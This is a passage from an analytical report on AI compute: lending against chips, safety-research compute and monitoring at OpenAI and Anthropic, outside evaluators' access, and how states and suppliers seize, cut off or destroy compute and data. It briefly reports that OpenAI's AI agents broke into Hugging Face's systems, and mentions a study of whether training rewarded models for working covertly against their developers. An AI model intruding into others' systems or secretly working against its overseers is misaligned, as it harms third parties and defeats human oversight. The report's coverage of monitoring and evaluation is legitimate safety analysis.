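With a 30% fall, selling the chip would always cover the debt, though only just in the second year, but with a 40% fall the sale would fall short for as long as any debt remained. Lenders therefore rely mainly on the customer's contract. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so lenders were largely relying on Microsoft to keep paying.

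A non-profit that studies AI safety has no such customer, so it can't borrow this way. It needs a grant, a public scheme or a developer willing to share.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to research how to ensure that AI systems much more intelligent than humans do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

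The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If that is what it had secured, 20% would be about 20,600, which would have been only 1.2% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not received, in which case both figures are too low. The wording also allowed a less generous reading, in which the 20% was a total to spread over four years, giving the team an average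 of 5% of the original amount at any time.

OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work needed extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute that work used. The system covers certain kinds of training and testing with OpenAI's strongest models, and all use of its Astra model with tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for it. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* stresses that the figure isn't 20% of the company's chips, budget or staff.

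Monitoring is more a safety precaution than research, but the requirement to monitor is better designed than the 2023 promise. The compute used for monitoring grows with the activity being monitored, and staff who want to run that activity have to run the monitoring too.

Neither figure shows how much of OpenAI's compute goes to safety research. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* looks at publications instead, using an AI model to sort developers' research by title. That method can't measure compute, because a short essay counts as much as an experiment on thousands of chips.

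Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's minimum averages $200 million a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the minimum would equal about 0.5% of its yearly spending on compute and infrastructure, though Anthropic may well invest more.

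### What safety researchers can get elsewhere

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs one of the largest funds for outside researchers. The fund, called the Alignment Project, had over £27 million and made its first grants in February 2026 to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and that some include access to compute. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money and says it has no influence over who receives the grants.

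With the whole fund, the researchers could rent about 1,900 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. That is roughly 0.1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent the same sum on compute and infrastructure about every eight hours.

But a lot of useful safety research doesn't need a leading developer's cluster. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so each full training run in the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues needed roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations. At 40% of peak speed, that takes around 16,000 H100-hours and costs about $32,000. Britain's basic route would cover more than half of one run, and its largest would cover more than 80 runs.

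Compute may also become a partial substitute for researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated AI researchers mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. If such results hold up, a funder could expand safety research by providing compute, without first finding and training more scientists.

The study is a developer's account of its own work. Mitigating a failure doesn't mean eliminating it, and somebody had already identified the failures the study targeted. Finding a problem nobody has noticed may be much harder, and human researchers may matter most there. The same compute can also run automated research that makes models more capable, so cheaper research doesn't by itself favour safety.

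Outsiders would need a lot of compute to use this approach. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using AI agents that would have cost an outside customer more than $600 a day. At that rate, the smallest typical grant from the Alignment Project would cover one researcher's agents for about 105 days, with nothing left for a salary.

### Access that chips can't provide

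A researcher with plenty of chips still can't examine a model whose weights and training records are on a developer's private servers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, needed the participating developers to share their most capable internal models. METR also saw the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The developers then approved which of that information METR could publish.

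In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House document in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

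The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. The companies are cautious because they can't recall a published report the way they can take back an evaluator's laptop, so they have to settle beforehand what the report may contain.

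Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluator wide access and a lot of control over what it publishes. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports and can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get weaker terms; SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

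OpenAI announced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, on questions such as whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. OpenAI can remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

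The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Based on the published terms, this seems right, because OpenAI decides which resources each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can follow a problem from one team to another.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, even if the written agreement is generous.

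Paying evaluators also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which Accenture owns, and Anthropic will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already had a commercial partnership, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work, which avoids the conflict but favours organisations with rich donors.

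Even with full access, an independent evaluator can learn only a limited amount from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. Evaluators embedded in a company can partly overcome this limit by studying what models do in its daily work, but only for as long as the company lets them stay.

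## Who can seize, disable or destroy compute and data?

Borrowers and evaluators use other people's chips and models by agreement. Governments, suppliers and armed forces can also act without the owner's agreement, in five main ways.

| Action | Who can do it | What they have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the object | Whoever controls the place where it is | Chips or drives, which need power, staff and spare parts |
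| Taking the company | The state whose law governs the company | Its decisions, as far as staff and foreign plants obey them |
| Compelling the service | A state that can punish the supplier | The service, as long as the supplier's staff do the work |
| Switching the service off | The supplier, or a state that can give it orders | Nothing new, but the user loses the service at once |
| Destroying the equipment | Anyone who can hit the site or break into its network | Nothing |

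Lenders can take chips too, but only if the borrower breaks the loan agreement.

### Confiscating chips and drives

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash while investigating smuggling to China. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers.

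If the whole $50 million had been chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, the government would have seized about 1,700 of them, or 0.25% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China. American officers could seize these chips because they could physically reach them. Once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, the officers can pursue only the people and money involved.

Police who take a server get whatever data they can decrypt, but unlike the server, the data may still be available to its owner in another copy. A state needs only one copy to read the data, but has to find every copy to deprive somebody of it. The need to find every copy also weakens deletion orders.

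### A host state and a foreign data centre

A host state that seizes a data centre and leaves the chips in place doesn't have to find new power and cooling for them. It may not get the owner's models, because the owner can encrypt the files and destroy the keys from abroad before anyone enters the building. But the state could download and run an open model instead.

The state would have to manage without the chipmaker's repairs, spare parts and software updates, and perhaps without the owner's engineers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, there would be one fault a year for every 11 chips. A restart fixes some faults, but even if every fault destroyed a chip, a site with 20,000 H100s and no replacements would still have about 15,000 working chips after three years.

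Russia's seizure of leased aircraft is the closest large-scale test of how long seized equipment stays useful. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying more than 500 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. EU sanctions required the owners to end the leases by 28 March. Russia restricted exports of the aircraft and let its airlines register them in Russia without the owners' consent. About 400, worth almost $10 billion, stayed in the country.

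Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and support, so Russian airlines took parts from some planes to keep others flying and bought more through middlemen. Reuters found customs records of at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reaching the airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, sent an Airbus to Iran for repairs. In 2024 Russian airlines carried about as many passengers as in 2021.

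The owners recovered much of their money, mostly from insurers. In June 2025 the High Court in London decided that the owners had lost their aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Russia restricted exports, and that the insurers covering war risks had to pay them more than $4.5 billion. Russia also bore some of the cost, as a Russian insurer had already paid AerCap, the largest leasing company, $645 million for 17 aircraft and some spare engines that Aeroflot kept.

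Russia's seizure of planes suggests that a state can use seized equipment for years without the maker's help. But Russian airlines already employed pilots and mechanics who knew the planes. A state that seized a data centre run by foreigners might have few people who could operate it. This shortage would protect the owner less in countries where local companies run the sites.

An airliner also stays useful for about 25 years, while AI chips go out of date in about five. A state that seized chips would probably get no new ones from the United States. The Emirates, for example, planned to import so many chips each year that they could soon lose more compute from cancelled shipments than they had gained from a seizure.

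### The Dutch government and Nexperia

A state that takes control of a company may gain less than it expects if the company's plants are in several countries. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on essential goods, which nobody had used before. The law let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A week later a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who founded Wingtech, and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

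The Dutch authorities now controlled Nexperia's head office, but about 70% of the chips it made in Europe went to China for packaging, the step that turns a piece of silicon into a usable part. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico. Nexperia's Chinese unit told staff they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the head office stopped sending it silicon.

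China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the minister suspended his order on the 19th, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

The minister may have kept some technology in Europe, but he couldn't keep the company working because China controlled a later stage of production. A state that took over a cloud company would face a similar problem with the company's foreign data centres, whose managers have to obey local law. It could still use the company's chips at home, since a data centre can work without the company's other sites.

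### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its Claude models on the government's terms. The military had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon objected that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

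On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that he threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to change its terms or retrain a model. The court noted that the threats were inconsistent, because the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while using the Act treated it as essential.

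Anthropic refused, and the government chose to exclude it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the changeover, although the company had already offered to. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, and in early March he designated the company a risk under two laws.

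The Pentagon already had much of what it needed to keep using Claude, because its version ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivering it, and can't see what the military asks it. The two restrictions were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

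But the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for better models. Developers can't update Claude like ordinary software; they have to train a new model to replace it. Some of a model's refusals come from its training, so a government that kept the file would still need skilled engineers to remove them. An order under the Defense Production Act might secure a new model, but it would be hard to tell whether reluctant staff had done their best work.

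The courts reached different results because the two laws define supply chain risk differently. Under the first, the risk must come from an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, even with good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge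 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive acts and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor whose lawful restrictions the government disliked.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and on the updates it could in theory send. The National Law Review warns that this reasoning could let the government designate any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The majority's concern makes sense for a service that the supplier runs, but it is weaker for a model already on the government's systems, because Anthropic could influence only the next version.

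The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. It missed its own end-of-August deadline and confirmed only in October that it had stopped, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Claude was part of Maven, the military's main system for sorting satellite images and other intelligence. A former defence official says this made Claude difficult to remove quickly, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report relaying the BBC's account. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request.

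The government never tested whether it could compel Anthropic to work on its terms. It didn't need to, because Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed agreements with the Pentagon during the dispute. If there had been only one capable supplier, the government would have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act and less ability to punish a refusal by taking its business elsewhere. That punishment also had limited effect on a company this large, whose reported value had risen above $900 billion since the ban.

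### Cutting off a customer abroad

A supplier that runs the service itself has more power over its customers than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara. Nayara said Microsoft had also locked the company out of its own data, although it had paid for its licences and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider and sued in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

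The EU sanctions disrupted Nayara's daily work because the company's supplier did a lot of business in Europe, even though India had not agreed to the sanctions and the EU had no power over Nayara's offices.

Accounts conflict about a similar case at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

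Both versions can be true if the court closed Khan's account itself to protect the service for everyone else. Either way, the prosecutor lost his account because of American sanctions, so who made the final decision matters less for judging the court's dependence on Microsoft than for judging Microsoft itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

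Customers who own their chips don't face this risk, unless the chips have locks that let someone disable them remotely.

### Sovereign clouds and data embassies

Some governments have turned to sovereign clouds, which are cloud services designed to limit foreign control. Their ownership varies. Amazon owns the one it opened in Germany in January 2026, although staff who live in the EU run it. The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in French data centres.

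A foreign owner remains subject to its own country's law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent. A customer can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the only key, but the provider can still end the service.

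Local ownership makes it harder for the US government to give the operator orders. But Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates. If Microsoft had to stop supplying them, the software would keep running but gradually become unsafe as attackers found new flaws. European clouds also buy most of their AI chips from American companies. They would keep the chips they have, but foreign export controls can stop them from getting more.

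A state can protect its data by storing copies in a "data embassy" in another country. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential databases, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre there. Luxembourg's police may not enter Estonia's part of the site without permission, just as they may not enter an embassy. If an invader seized every government server in Estonia, officials abroad could still show who owned which land.

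This arrangement depends on Luxembourg keeping its promise and supplying electricity. It also doesn't protect against suppliers, because a software company can withdraw its product from an embassy as easily as from any other customer.

Bahrain offered foreign companies something similar in 2018, with a law under which data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centres is subject to the law of the customers' own country. The law limits what Bahrain's courts can demand, but it cannot protect the buildings from an attack by another state.

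### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that this was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a war.

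Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that firefighting had caused further water damage (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). At one site the fire service shut off the backup generators as well as the main supply (404 Media). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region stopped working properly. Some Amazon services were still down ten days later.

Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or flood shouldn't affect them all. But the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for an enemy with many drones to hit several. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.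 An attacker can also shut a site down without hitting the servers, by disabling enough of the cooling equipment outside.

More attacks followed on both sides. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* lists these:

- On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran that belonged to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah.
- On 1 April a drone reportedly hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain.
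- On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. Cruise missiles later hit the site, and Iranian state media said the missiles had destroyed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

### What survived

On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved to other regions using backups or data they could still reach, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). These customers lost the use of the buildings but kept their files.

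Copying data therefore protects only those who make the copy in time and store it far enough away. In March, after the first strike, Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to move, and they had a few weeks to do so before the second zone failed and it was too late. MongoDB, which runs databases for others on Amazon's cloud, told its customers that it could no longer move or back up anything in Bahrain (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)).

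Large data collections are slow to move out of a country. A file of model weights can be sent abroad in minutes, but 10 petabytes of government records would take about 93 days at 10 gigabits a second. In 2022 Ukraine moved roughly that amount abroad with Amazon's help, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices. Its parliament had changed the law to let government data be moved abroad only a week before the Russian invasion.

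Data localisation laws can make it illegal to move data abroad. A cybersecurity specialist cited in Desmarais (2026), *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, calls these laws the main limit on shifting work elsewhere after an attack. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that the strikes weaken the case for keeping a nation's data within its borders. A data embassy is a compromise for governments that want to protect data from foreign courts but also want a copy abroad in case of missile strikes.

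### Why Iran chose these targets

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to find out how the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. There is little evidence that the centres supported such work. US rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, and no one has shown that Amazon had it. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt ordinary life.

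The uncertainty also makes it hard to judge whether the strikes were legal. The laws of war protect civilian buildings, but an attacker may target one that serves the enemy's military if the military advantage outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can rarely know what a building is being used for, because a cloud company can move military work between sites in minutes and doesn't publish its customers' names. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews that the sites hit were very probably civilian sites and unlawful targets. Military use of commercial clouds makes it harder for owners to prove in future wars that their sites are civilian.

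The strikes hit general cloud services, and there is no report that they destroyed a large cluster of AI chips. Losing such a cluster would be harder to recover from, because a developer could restore its model from a copy stored elsewhere within minutes but would have to wait for new chips and perhaps a new building. Until then, it would depend on whatever spare capacity it could rent.

The Emirates are reconsidering their planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi for this reason. A Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, says the options include underground or blast-resistant buildings and spreading the facilities out. More than a year after OpenAI announced that it would use part of the campus, no one had signed a lease. Spreading the buildings out would suit services that answer customers' questions, but it would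 make training a large model harder.
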